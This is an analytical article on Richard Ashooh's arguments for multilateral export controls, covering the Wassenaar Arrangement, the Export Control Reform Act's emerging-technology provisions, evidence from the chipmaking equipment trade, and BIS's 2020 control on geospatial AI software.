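# Richard Ashooh on multilateral export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

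## Ashooh's office, US export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Richard Ashooh ran US export control policy as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from August 2017 to July 2020. Export controls are rules that forbid sending items, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. Since 2018, in government and in industry, Ashooh has argued that controls on sensitive technology work far better when the countries that produce the technology adopt them together, but he has changed his mind about where governments should coordinate them. In office he favoured the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). By 2023 he was calling Wassenaar and its sister bodies ill-suited to complex supply chains, and he proposed a smaller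 group of producer countries.

### Career

In his *Opening Statement before the Senate Banking Committee*, Ashooh (2017) recalled starting his career on the US Senate staff, where he worked on the transfer of technology to adversary nations. He remarked that the countries of concern at the time, China, the Soviet Union and Iran, were more or less the same ones that concerned export officials in 2017. After leaving the Senate, he spent more than two decades in the aerospace industry, where he had to comply with export controls. He spent much of that time at an electronics business owned by Lockheed and later by BAE Systems. The business grew from $800 million to nearly $5 billion while he was there, according to *Richard Ashooh*, a biography published by the Carsey School of Public Policy, the University of New Hampshire institute where he is a senior fellow.

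Ashooh opened his statement to the senators considering his nomination with the Pine Tree Riot, a colonial protest in New Hampshire against the British Crown's policy of reserving the best pines for Royal Navy masts. He described the policy as "in effect an export control". He also said that commercial firms now lead in fields of technology where the national security establishment once did. A control on such technology affects companies whose customers are mostly civilian and often foreign.

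The Senate confirmed Ashooh in August 2017, and ProPublica's *Richard "Rich" Ashooh* says he joined the Commerce Department on 14 August. He worked in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US controls on dual-use exports. His resignation took effect on 16 July 2020. Freifeld (2020), in *U.S. Commerce official resigns, viewed as moderating voice on China export issues*, reported that people familiar with him considered him neither a hardliner nor a dove. He signed a rule that let US companies work with the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei on industry standards, and he played a part in allowing General Electric to keep supplying engines for a Chinese airliner. He also signed off on adding the surveillance camera maker Hikvision and dozens of other Chinese organisations to the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties to which US sales are restricted.

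Later in 2020 he joined Lam Research, a US maker of chipmaking equipment. An undated speaker biography from the trade show SEMICON Korea gives his title as Corporate Vice President of Global Trade and Government Affairs, a role that covers export compliance and lobbying. He was still speaking for Lam in October 2025, when he sat on a geopolitics panel described in the industry association SEMI's *Executive Panel* (2025).

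Ashooh's employer, Lam, has a large stake in export controls. China supplied $2.89 billion, or 35 percent, of its revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026, and the company said US licensing rules had already cut its sales there, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam gains if its foreign competitors face the same restrictions, which is a reason to read his later statements with some care, though he was arguing for joint controls two years before he joined the company.

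### How a US export control works

At a July 2019 Senate Banking Committee hearing, Eric Hirschhorn, who headed BIS before Ashooh joined it, said that the Defense Department tries to give American soldiers the best equipment, while BIS tries to keep the best equipment from their adversaries (*Export Control Reform Implementation*, 2020).

The main instrument is the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use and less sensitive military items that may need an export licence. Each entry has a classification number and defines the item by technical parameters, such as a chip's processing performance. Hirschhorn told the senators that entries have to be this specific because due process requires that exporters be able to tell whether a rule covers their product. He said officials find it hard to write a precise enough rule until people are applying a new technology in fairly definite ways. This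 makes it difficult to control technologies early.

"Export" here covers shipping an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another and, in some cases, transferring it within a single foreign country. It also covers releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States.

Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS sorts countries into groups with different licence requirements and moves countries between groups as relations change. In 2020, it moved Ukraine from Group D, which holds countries of concern, to the more favourable Group B (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). Within Group D, subgroup D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

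The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a recent rule on advanced AI chips, shows how fine the distinctions can be. Exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. It exempted shipments to US-headquartered companies in those five countries, provided they meet reporting requirements, so whether a chip sent to Malaysia needs a licence can depend on who owns the data centre.

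BIS shares these decisions with other departments. The Commerce Secretary must consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy in running the system, and those departments also help review licence applications. Disputes over security can go up to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, an interagency body that the Assistant Secretary chairs. Ashooh chaired it for three years, which gave him a central place in the process, but a new control still needed support from departments he did not run.

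US licensing also covers some goods that never enter the United States. A foreign-made product generally falls under US rules if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled US content (the threshold is lower for a few heavily sanctioned countries). The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to certain items that foreign companies make with US technology or equipment, whatever their US content. In May 2020, while Ashooh was in office, BIS amended that rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools. *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020), written by the law firm Covington for its clients, explains the change.

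Three terms describe how many governments stand behind a control.

A unilateral control is one that a single country imposes without matching controls elsewhere. The November 2026 chip rule is an example, since BIS set its terms in a US regulation. The foreign direct product rule is usually unilateral too. It binds factories in other countries without requiring those countries' governments to pass their own rules.

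Multilateral controls are those that governments agree on in one of the four standing export control regimes. Three of these deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and most other dual-use technology. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) reported that BIS published controls on six categories of emerging technology in October 2020, after the regimes had adopted those controls.

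A plurilateral control is one that a few like-minded countries coordinate outside the regimes. The US restrictions of October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking tools began as a unilateral measure and became plurilateral over the following months, as the US government obtained agreements from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to impose similar controls. William Reinsch, a former Commerce official who once held Hirschhorn's post, described this change in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a 2023 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

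Officials don't always follow these definitions. They often use "multilateral" in its ordinary sense, to mean any arrangement among more than two countries. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, traced the narrower sense to scholars and policymakers who, after the Cold War, came to reserve the word for relatively open bodies with diverse members. Readers may therefore need to check whether someone praising "multilateral" controls means the four regimes or any joint action.

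### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar replaced a very different body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States coordinated its export controls from 1949. CoCom brought together most NATO members, Japan and Australia. It explicitly targeted the Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states, and it worked largely in secret, partly to spare member governments criticism at home. Despite its name, CoCom was plurilateral by modern definitions.

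From the 1970s, governments set up the other three regimes alongside CoCom. These were open to many more states and targeted the spread of weapons of mass destruction rather than a particular country or bloc. After the Cold War ended, CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and two years later they joined other states, including Russia, to found Wassenaar on the more open model. Slides from the law firm Akin Gump (2022) list bringing Russia into the regimes as one of the goals of the period, when controls meant to contain the Soviet Union largely fell away.

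Wassenaar therefore has no named target country. Its members agree on what to control, and each decides for itself whether to license a particular sale to a particular buyer. Unlike CoCom members, Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports, as Reinsch pointed out. If one government refuses to license a machine for a Chinese customer, another may therefore approve the same sale without breaking any rule.

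Wassenaar works by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia and the United States, can block a new entry on the lists or the admission of a new member. Critics have come to regard this veto as Wassenaar's main defect, particularly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Changes to the lists follow a yearly cycle. Governments prepare proposals well in advance, and the members decide on them at a single plenary meeting, normally in December. No treaty compels members to comply with the lists, and an agreed change applies to exporters only when their own government writes it into law.

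That last step can be slow. The members agreed a batch of changes in December 2017, four months after Ashooh took office, and BIS put them into US regulations ten months later, on 24 October 2018, according to *BIS Implements 2017 Wassenaar Changes* (2018), a report in the trade newsletter WTTL. The rule revised 50 entries on the Commerce Control List but left out the changes on cyber-intrusion software, a contentious subject that BIS was handling in a separate rule. Other members implement changes on their own timetables.

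### What the 2018 Act requires on emerging technologies

For years the US export control system had rested on an expired statute that presidents kept in effect through annual emergency declarations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018, gave the system a permanent basis. Ashooh led the Commerce Department's work on the Act. Much of the Act codified what BIS was already doing, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) observed, but the provisions on new technology gave the agency substantial work to do.

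In the Act's statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress declared that export controls "that are multilateral are most effective" and that controls should be coordinated with the regimes. It added that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific US national security and foreign policy interests. Congress also told the Commerce Secretary to set up a process for assessing foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get comparable items from other countries in sufficient quality and quantity to make a US control ineffective.

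None of this prohibits unilateral controls. The policy statement ranks them below joint ones and leaves the executive branch room to use them.

A separate section deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". Congress defined neither term, but in practice emerging technologies are new ones whose military uses are still taking shape, while foundational technologies are older and already widely used. The President must set up an ongoing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify technologies of either kind that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that certain existing controls do not already cover. Akin Gump's lawyers, however, read this as in effect requiring BIS to lead.

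Before the agencies choose a technology to control, the U.S. Code requires them to consider its development in foreign countries, the effect a control may have on its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. They must draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment and advice from outside experts, and they must give the public a chance to comment. An official who wanted to control a technology that several other countries were also developing would therefore have to consider whether the control would mostly hurt American laboratories.

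Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary must establish "appropriate controls" on its export. At a minimum, and with some exceptions, these must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. Those countries include China. Beyond that minimum, the Secretary can decide how strict to be, and may impose interim controls, for instance by telling an individual company that it needs a licence.

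Taking a new control to the regimes is also mandatory, but that duty belongs to the Secretary of State. In consultation with the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, the Secretary "shall propose" that the relevant regimes add each identified technology to their lists. BIS can supply the technical case and press for a proposal, but State formally submits it.

Congress also provided that if a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible US agency may determine whether national security concerns warrant keeping the unilateral control, which does not lapse automatically. The wording implies that a US control may already be in force during the negotiations, so BIS could impose a control first and seek partners afterwards, or wait until a regime had acted. The section, headed *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and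 foundational technologies*, still showed no amendment in April 2026.

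## The argument for controlling technology jointly

Congress wrote its preference for multilateral controls into law in August 2018. Earlier that year, Ashooh had briefly made the case for them to both chambers at hearings on a bill to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks. He appeared because the Commerce Department is a member of the committee.

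### Denying the buyer

In January 2018, Ashooh told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls "are significantly more effective when they are implemented multilaterally" (*Statement of Richard E. Ashooh*, 2018). He reasoned that joint controls help ensure that every country able to produce a technology restricts it, which makes it harder for "parties of concern" to acquire. He repeated the passage word for word to a House subcommittee that March, in a second *Statement of Richard E. Ashooh* (2018).

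Representative Denny Heck, one of the bill's sponsors, asked Ashooh what would be missing if Congress modernised export controls but left CFIUS alone. Ashooh replied that export controls had the advantage of letting the United States work with partner nations. When partners agree to deny a technology to a common adversary, he said, that is "far more potent a solution than just a unilateral control", and he wanted CFIUS to be able to cooperate with allies in the same way. The exchange is in *Evaluating CFIUS* (2018), the House Financial Services Committee's transcript of the hearing. Ashooh's answers dealt with emerging technologies in general and did not mention AI.

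Ashooh's 2018 argument depends on three premises, which he left mostly unstated: more than one country can make most sensitive technologies, a buyer refused by one country will try another, and a buyer refused by every capable country has no other supplier. All three concern keeping technology from buyers who should not have it. Ashooh did not yet argue that acting alone damages American companies.

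The preference for joint controls wasn't limited to the Trump administration, since Hirschhorn, President Obama's head of BIS, also supported them at the July 2019 Senate hearing. Agreement between two experienced officials is some evidence for joint controls, but it doesn't show how often refused buyers find another supplier.

### A hypothetical market with three suppliers

Suppose one company in each of countries A, B and C makes a machine for inspecting chips. A factory in a fourth country orders 100 machines a year at $10 million each, 50 from A's company, 30 from B's and 20 from C's. Country A then refuses all licences for sales to the factory.

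If the companies in B and C can build 50 more machines between them, and their machines are as good, the factory still gets its 100 machines. Country A has not deprived the factory of any machines, and A's company has lost $500 million a year in sales. If all three companies spend 15 percent of revenue on research, A's company has $75 million less to spend on it each year, and its competitors have $75 million more.

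The result changes with the competitors' spare capacity and with the number of governments that join in:

| Who refuses to sell | Spare capacity elsewhere | Machines the factory gets | Sales A's company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 machines or more | 100 | 50 |
| A | 10 machines each in B and C | 70 | 50 |
| A and B | 10 machines in C | 30 | 50 |
| A, B and C | None | 0 | 50 |
| A, B and C, but only for the newest model (20 of the 100 machines) | None for that model | 80 | 10 |

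Country A has half the market in every row, so market share alone doesn't determine whether its control works. In the second row, A denies the factory 30 machines by acting alone, but only until B and C expand production.

A's company also loses the same 50 sales whether its government acts alone or persuades both of the others to join a full ban. A joint ban stops competitors from taking those sales but doesn't restore them, so any benefit to A's industry is in its position relative to theirs.

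### Sole suppliers and foreign factories

When only one company makes an item, buyers have no substitute, so a single government can cut off access. The standard example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines when William Reinsch's team at CSIS studied the equipment industry. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch (2024) described EUV as a prime example of the power of export controls, but he thought broad unilateral controls made much less sense for tools with several suppliers.

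The Dutch government held this power, however, and Washington had to persuade it to act. Washington succeeded in July 2019, during Ashooh's time in office, when the Netherlands cancelled a licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processor chips. Even a sole supplier can lose its leverage as buyers find other methods. Reinsch noted that Huawei and a partner had patented a way to make finer patterns with older lithography machines and extra etching steps, though analysts expected the method to reach a limit.

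The foreign direct product rule gives the United States another way to restrict sales by foreign suppliers. In the hypothetical market, A could stop B's sales if B's machine depended on A's technology. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of five leading equipment makers by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that existing authority could cover any foreign-made chipmaking tool, because all such tools contain chips produced with US technology.

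If so, Washington could legally do without much of the agreement Ashooh wanted, but in practice it has held back. The Select Committee found that the rule for equipment exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two that matter most. Allied governments regard the rule as overreach, and according to Reinsch, some reportedly told Washington they would not help enforce a wider version. Foreign companies can also design American parts out of their products. One industry participant told Reinsch's team about a Japanese toolmaker that was doing this and advertising its machines as free of US controls.

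### Lost sales and research money

Ashooh's later testimony gave more weight to allies and then added an economic argument. On 29 September 2022, as the Senate Banking Committee considered whether to screen American investment abroad, Ashooh (2022) told it in *Statement of Richard Ashooh* that US goals are "far more impactful with a coordinated, global response", but he asked only that senators give "some consideration" to alignment with partner nations. Eight days later, the Commerce Department imposed the October 2022 chip controls. In February 2023, he told the House Financial Services Committee that alignment deserved "high priority", in a *Statement of Richard Ashooh* (2023) that reused much of the earlier text.

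Ashooh also said that when the US controls a technology alone, American companies lose market leadership, which weakens their ability to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Foreign substitutes replace their products in the supply chain, and China buys sensitive technology from US allies instead. He concluded that unilateral policy "will ultimately fail" against both the security threat and the economic one.

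Ashooh had hinted at this in March 2018, when he told the House subcommittee that China was using its huge market as "almost a bludgeon" against US industries that need large markets. But the research argument that day came from Representative Trey Hollingsworth, who said companies use income from selling older technology abroad to develop the next generation. He worried that new restrictions would cut off that money.

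*Statement of Richard Ashooh* (Ashooh, January 2024) repeated the prediction of failure but left out the passage on research. He warned that China would buy from "countries unbound by shared national security objectives", where a year earlier he had written "our allies". Between the two statements, Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own equipment controls. The 2024 statement is the only one of his five to mention AI, which it lists with quantum computing and semiconductors as fields in which a "small handful of countries" have the most advanced capabilities. This makes the first premise more precise and more favorable to his aim of an agreement in a new group, because several countries can supply the technology, but few enough that they might agree.

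Ashooh gave these three later statements while working for Lam, whose etching and deposition machines compete directly with those of Tokyo Electron of Japan, and he did not mention Lam in any of them. In 2022 and 2023 he said he was testifying as a former assistant secretary, and in 2024 he said "My comments today are my own", drawn from his time in office. Still, he made the argument about lost markets and research in his testimony only after he had joined a company that could lose sales.

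Ashooh's connection to Lam means the argument has to be judged on the evidence rather than on his word, though much of that evidence also comes from equipment makers. The argument may still be right, and Hollingsworth had made it years earlier with no connection to Lam.

### Evidence from chipmaking equipment

American, Japanese and Dutch companies all sell chipmaking equipment to China, under rules of different strictness. Reinsch cited an industry estimate that the United States accounted for 47 percent of the value added in the global market for this equipment in 2022, compared with 26 percent for Japan, 18 percent for the European Union and 3 percent each for South Korea and China.

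His team combined public data with industry interviews and found signs that Chinese chip factories were replacing American machines in at least four categories: deposition, etching, process control and testing. Some factories bought from Chinese makers and others from companies in third countries. Several US toolmakers said they had quickly lost share to third-country suppliers after the controls. Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment and related tools to China rose 82 percent in a year, to $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024.

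Reinsch attributed part of the shift to differences between the allies' rules. Japanese and Dutch companies could keep engineers at Chinese factories to service their machines, while US companies faced tighter limits. He also found that Chinese buyers were avoiding American tools that no rule covered, because they feared later rules would cover them.

The strongest figures in the study come from an April 2024 paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It linked the announcement of controls to an 8.6 percent fall in revenue at the affected US suppliers. Non-US companies selling to the same Chinese targets had higher revenue and profits afterwards. Both results would be expected if Ashooh is right.

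The interviews are weaker evidence because the companies that described their losses would gain from looser US rules or tighter foreign ones, and because two US toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the research by Reinsch and colleagues. The team acknowledged that there was too little public data to estimate how much business had moved to third countries.

The Select Committee later obtained some of the missing data from the companies. It looked at sales to Chinese entities that were on US restricted lists at the time of sale. Between 2022 and 2024, these sales fell by 56 percent at the three big US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, to $786 million. The combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron to such entities more than tripled, with ASML's reaching $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion.

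These totals overstate the business that Americans lost to foreigners. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, for which it has no real American competitor, so most of its gain can't have come at Lam's expense. Tokyo Electron's figure is better evidence of lost business. Washington also added companies to its lists during the period, and any purchases those companies kept making from ASML or Tokyo Electron were included in the totals from then on. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without the difference in rules.

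Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, came to a different view of what controls do to China's own industry. For CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which the RAND Corporation funded, he examined Chinese policy documents, company accounts and market data, and found no simple relationship between controls and Chinese technological progress. China had set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in 2015, three years before the US action against the telecommunications company ZTE that alarmed its leaders. It made some of its fastest progress in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no export controls. Research spending at eight listed Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. (The eight do not include Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no such figures.)

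The two studies also differ widely on how far China has got. Reinsch reported that the share of chipmaking tools produced domestically nearly doubled in a year, to 40 percent in 2023. Allen put Chinese companies' share of equipment purchases in China at 9.6 percent by value in the same year, and cited an outside estimate of 15 percent. The Select Committee's figure was 14 percent, up from 6 percent in 2020. I would not rely much on the 40 percent, because the three estimates by value are so close together.

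Allen's revenue data don't fit well with the claim about lost sales. The three big US toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. He thought the most likely reason was that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the rules tightened again. Reinsch accepted that sales were rising but argued that they would have risen much more without the controls. Neither study measured US toolmakers' research spending, so neither tested the last step in Ashooh's economic argument, from lost sales to a lost lead.

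Equipment makers have played down the loss of Chinese customers. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in July 2024 that the company models global demand for wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, and that the location of the factories doesn't matter. On this reasoning, if China can't build a plant, someone else will build it and buy the machines. But that holds only if the controls stop China from building the plant. When a Chinese factory replaces a Lam machine with one from Tokyo Electron, the plant stays in China and Lam gains no new customer elsewhere. ASML's reasoning therefore supports joint controls.

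Allen and Reinsch hold similar views on that point. Allen, of CSIS, wrote that it was important to bring in Japan and the Netherlands so that their companies would not supply what American companies no longer could. He also found that US companies had avoided early controls by shipping from their own factories abroad. These companies' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. A control that covers only goods shipped from the United States can therefore move production abroad even when the American company keeps the customer.

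### What agreement costs

Buyers can stock up on equipment while governments negotiate joint controls. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers had bought so much equipment that they would need time to "digest" it, and Allen took this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. The five companies that the Select Committee investigated sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 66 percent more than in 2022.

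When a congressman asked Ashooh in March 2018 whether the country could safely put off the CFIUS bill, he quoted the Commerce Secretary, who had said that each day of delay added a day of risk. In January 2020 his bureau unilaterally controlled one kind of geospatial software before seeking agreement at Wassenaar. Acting first avoids the delay of waiting for agreement, but exporters lose some sales until partners join.

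Partners may also agree only to weaker controls. Talks on a full agreement with Japan and the Netherlands reportedly broke down over equipment for making memory and older processor chips, and Reinsch thought the United States would probably have to loosen some of its own rules to get one. In the hypothetical market, a joint ban on the newest model denies the factory 20 machines. A total ban by A alone denies it none if B and C can replace all 50 of A's machines, but 30 if they can replace only 20. Whether to accept a weaker agreement therefore depends on how quickly competitors can expand, which officials would have to estimate for each technology.

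Under a narrow agreement, buyers also switch to the next-best product. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced machines of the generation before EUV. The Select Committee found that Chinese orders for the next model down then nearly tripled. Chinese factories can use that model to make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently.

Some gaps would remain even if every foreign supplier agreed. The committee's figures suggest that Lam may have moved sales from restricted Chinese companies to others that were taking over their work but that Washington had not yet listed. The committee did not allege that Lam had broken any law. Allies that copied the American list would have had the same gap.

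The most serious limit on joint controls is China's own equipment industry. Reinsch expected the move away from American machines to benefit Chinese toolmakers more than those in third countries. No agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands can stop a Chinese factory from buying a Chinese machine, so joint controls can deny China a tool only while its own companies can't make a good enough version. The controls can slow those companies by withholding parts and expertise. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, credits equipment controls with significantly setting back China's production of AI chips. But Allen thought no change in US or allied policy would persuade China to give up replacing foreign equipment, and he advised governments to concentrate on making the effort slower and more expensive.

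## How BIS used Wassenaar from 2017 to 2020

BIS could act on Ashooh's preference each year, when the Wassenaar lists were revised. At the December 2018 and December 2019 plenaries, the members agreed on eleven controls that BIS then presented as covering emerging technologies. None covered AI. While Ashooh was in office, BIS controlled one kind of AI software on its own, but that control appears to have expired after three years without Wassenaar adopting it.

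### From a new technology to a US rule

A control starts when officials notice a sensitive technology that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes. Kevin Wolf, who held Ashooh's post under President Obama, explained with Emme and Monjay in *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports* that companies often alert officials to one by asking for a formal ruling on how to classify a new product. BIS also takes advice from industry, universities and federal laboratories. After ECRA became law, BIS helped set up interagency teams, each of which looked for candidates in one field. The teams could suggest either proposing a control to one of the regimes or imposing one unilaterally, according to *Emerging Technologies*, slides by Tongele (2020), a BIS engineer.

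Once the agencies agree on a text, the State Department submits it. Experts from the member governments meet several times a year, usually in Vienna, and much of their work is choosing parameters. In 2019, for example, they wanted to control the know-how for polishing silicon wafers for the most advanced chips. Flatness and surface defects both describe a wafer's quality, but the members chose flatness as the better measure of precision and set the limit at 20 nanometres. The text then goes to the December plenary.

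Turning Wassenaar decisions into US rules takes a long time. BIS needed ten months for those of December 2017. It published five of the December 2018 decisions in under six months but left the rest for a separate rule. *Federal Register Notices* (2020), BIS's index of that year's rules, shows that it was still correcting that separate rule in December 2020.

A proposal also has to be ready long before the plenary. On 13 December 2019, Matt Borman, Ashooh's deputy, said BIS was already "a little bit behind" with its proposals for 2020, especially those for Wassenaar (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Propose First Set of Emerging Tech Controls in Six Areas*). Not counting the interagency talks beforehand, if a proposal goes in around the new year, a US rule follows about a year and a half later in the quickest of these cases, and nearly two years later when BIS takes ten months.

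### The eleven controls

| Plenary and US rule | Item | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018; rule of 23 May 2019 | Microwave transistors | Amplify signals in radars, jammers and phone base stations |
| | Continuity of operation software | Gets a chip working again within a millisecond of an electromagnetic pulse |
| | Post-quantum cryptography | Encrypts data in ways meant to resist quantum computers |
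| | Underwater transducers used as hydrophones | Pick up sound in deep water, including from submarines |
| | Air-launch platforms | Carry space rockets aloft and release them in flight |
| December 2019; rule of 5 October 2020 | Hybrid machine tools | Combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting |
| | Computational lithography software | Corrects the patterns on masks for EUV chipmaking |
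| | Wafer-finishing technology | Makes wafers flat enough for 5-nanometre chips |
| | Digital forensics tools | Get past the security on a phone or computer and extract its data |
| | Communications monitoring software | Searches data from phone companies to map contacts or track people |
| | Sub-orbital craft | Fly above the stratosphere and land without completing an orbit |

Of these, the two controls on making advanced chips are the most closely related to AI. AI developers use these chips, but so do makers of phones and many other products.

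Most of the eleven were modest changes. Only two needed a new entry on the Commerce Control List, and BIS fitted the other nine into existing ones. The change on machine tools was a note that exporters should judge a milling machine by the usual criteria even if its maker had added a 3D printer. Companies were already selling post-quantum encryption when the members brought it under rules that had covered older algorithms since 1998. The continuity software fits the idea of an emerging technology better, because BIS controlled it before commercial versions were available, which it expected within a few years.

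It isn't possible to establish which of the eleven controls the United States proposed. Wassenaar members keep their negotiations confidential, and BIS did not name the governments that proposed the controls when it explained the first five in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) or the other six in the Federal Register (2020). The agreements are evidence that the forum still worked in those years, but not that Ashooh's bureau had persuaded the other members to adopt American ideas.

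The first five items also did not come from the new process Congress had ordered. ECRA was less than four months old when the plenary met, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* (2019) concluded that the members had almost certainly been considering these items before then. The 2019 items could have been a response to ECRA, since there was time to prepare them, but BIS's explanation does not establish whether they were.

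BIS chose how to present the Wassenaar changes. It usually put a whole year's changes into one rule, but in May 2019 it published five first, calling them essential to national security. It did the same with six more in October 2020, nearly three months after Ashooh had left. That "early implementation" took ten months, as long as the entire 2017 package had taken.

In both rules, BIS also wrote that carrying out Wassenaar decisions gave US companies "a level playing field with their competitors" in other member states. Ashooh's agency was using an economic argument for joint controls before he made one in testimony. But the sentence is nearly identical in both rules and doesn't mention research spending, so it is weak evidence of his own thinking.

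### The 2018 notice and the six proposals

The public part of the ECRA process began on 19 November 2018, when BIS asked for comments on how to identify emerging technologies. BIS listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum technology, 3D printing, and AI and machine learning. It received more than 200 comments. The 30-day comment period ended after the December plenary, so the comments could not have shaped that year's Wassenaar decisions.

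The notice only requested information and imposed no controls, but many companies feared what would follow. JD Supra's *Emerging Technologies to Be Controlled*, a legal briefing, described the United States as "unilaterally imposing additional controls". Wolf and colleagues thought BIS had encouraged such fears, fairly or not, by naming whole fields without saying what threat it saw in them. A category as broad as machine learning could cover a weapons programme or a photo app, and exporters could not tell which BIS meant.

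A year later, BIS seemed close to publishing specific rules. Borman told a forum in Brussels that it would propose controls in six areas, probably early in 2020. Export Compliance Daily listed them as quantum technology, semiconductor design, chemicals, biotechnology, AI and possibly 3D printing. Borman had hoped to publish some of the proposals sooner, but a lengthy interagency review had delayed them.

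The six never appeared as a set. Tongele's slides, from about September 2020, list what BIS had done on emerging technologies up to then, and there is no proposed rule among them. Some of Borman's areas can be matched to later measures:

- **Chemicals and biotechnology.** In June 2020, BIS published controls on 24 ingredients for chemical weapons and on a type of chamber for growing biological cultures. Both came through the Australia Group. In November, after Ashooh had left, it proposed a control on software for machines that assemble and synthesise genetic material. That was a proposal with a request for comments, the form Borman had promised.
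- **AI.** The geospatial software control followed within weeks of Borman's speech. It took effect at once, though, so it was not a proposed rule of the kind he had described.
- **Semiconductors and 3D printing.** The October 2020 rule dealt with both, but Wassenaar had agreed those changes before Borman spoke.
- **Quantum technology.** Tongele's slides show nothing new after the post-quantum encryption control of May 2019.

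Members of Congress complained that BIS was too slow. By January 2022, it had announced controls on about 40 emerging technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Drafting Foundational Tech Rules, Prioritizing Multilateral Controls, New BIS Official Says*. The measures on Tongele's slides come to 37 only if each chemical is counted separately, and 24 of those are the chemical weapons ingredients. Clifford Chance's *Six new Critical Technologies for CFIUS* (2020) fairly described BIS as designating emerging technologies "on a rolling basis" after the notice. BIS had asked about whole fields, but it controlled particular items, most of them through the regimes.

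### The control on geospatial AI software

On 17 December 2019, four days after Borman's speech, Ashooh signed a rule requiring a licence to send certain image-analysis software anywhere except Canada. BIS published the rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, on 6 January 2020. Wolf and colleagues called it the first dual-use control explicitly aimed at a kind of AI software.

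The software trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. A user first picks out examples of an object, such as a type of vehicle, and examples of other things. The software adjusts the vehicle examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation. It then uses both sets to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images, and the trained network looks for the same object in other pictures. BIS controlled only software that was specially designed for this work and covered all four steps, from picking examples to identifying objects. It did not control the know-how for writing such software.

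Even so, showing the source code to a foreign employee in the United States on a work visa now required a licence unless the employee was Canadian. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that this applied even if the employee had written the software.

#### The 0Y521 procedure

BIS made the rule under a procedure it had created in 2012 for items that might need controlling before officials had written a permanent entry. The procedure is named after the classification number 0Y521, in which "Y" stands for a letter giving the type of item (D for software) and "5" marks a unilateral control. To use it, Commerce must get the Defense and State departments to agree that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control.

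The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, provided the US government has submitted a proposal to the relevant regime. After three years, the control lapses unless either BIS has moved the item to another entry, or the Under Secretary who heads BIS decides that the national interest requires a further extension. BIS must publish any extension. If the control lapses, no entry describes the item, and companies can export most such goods without a licence.

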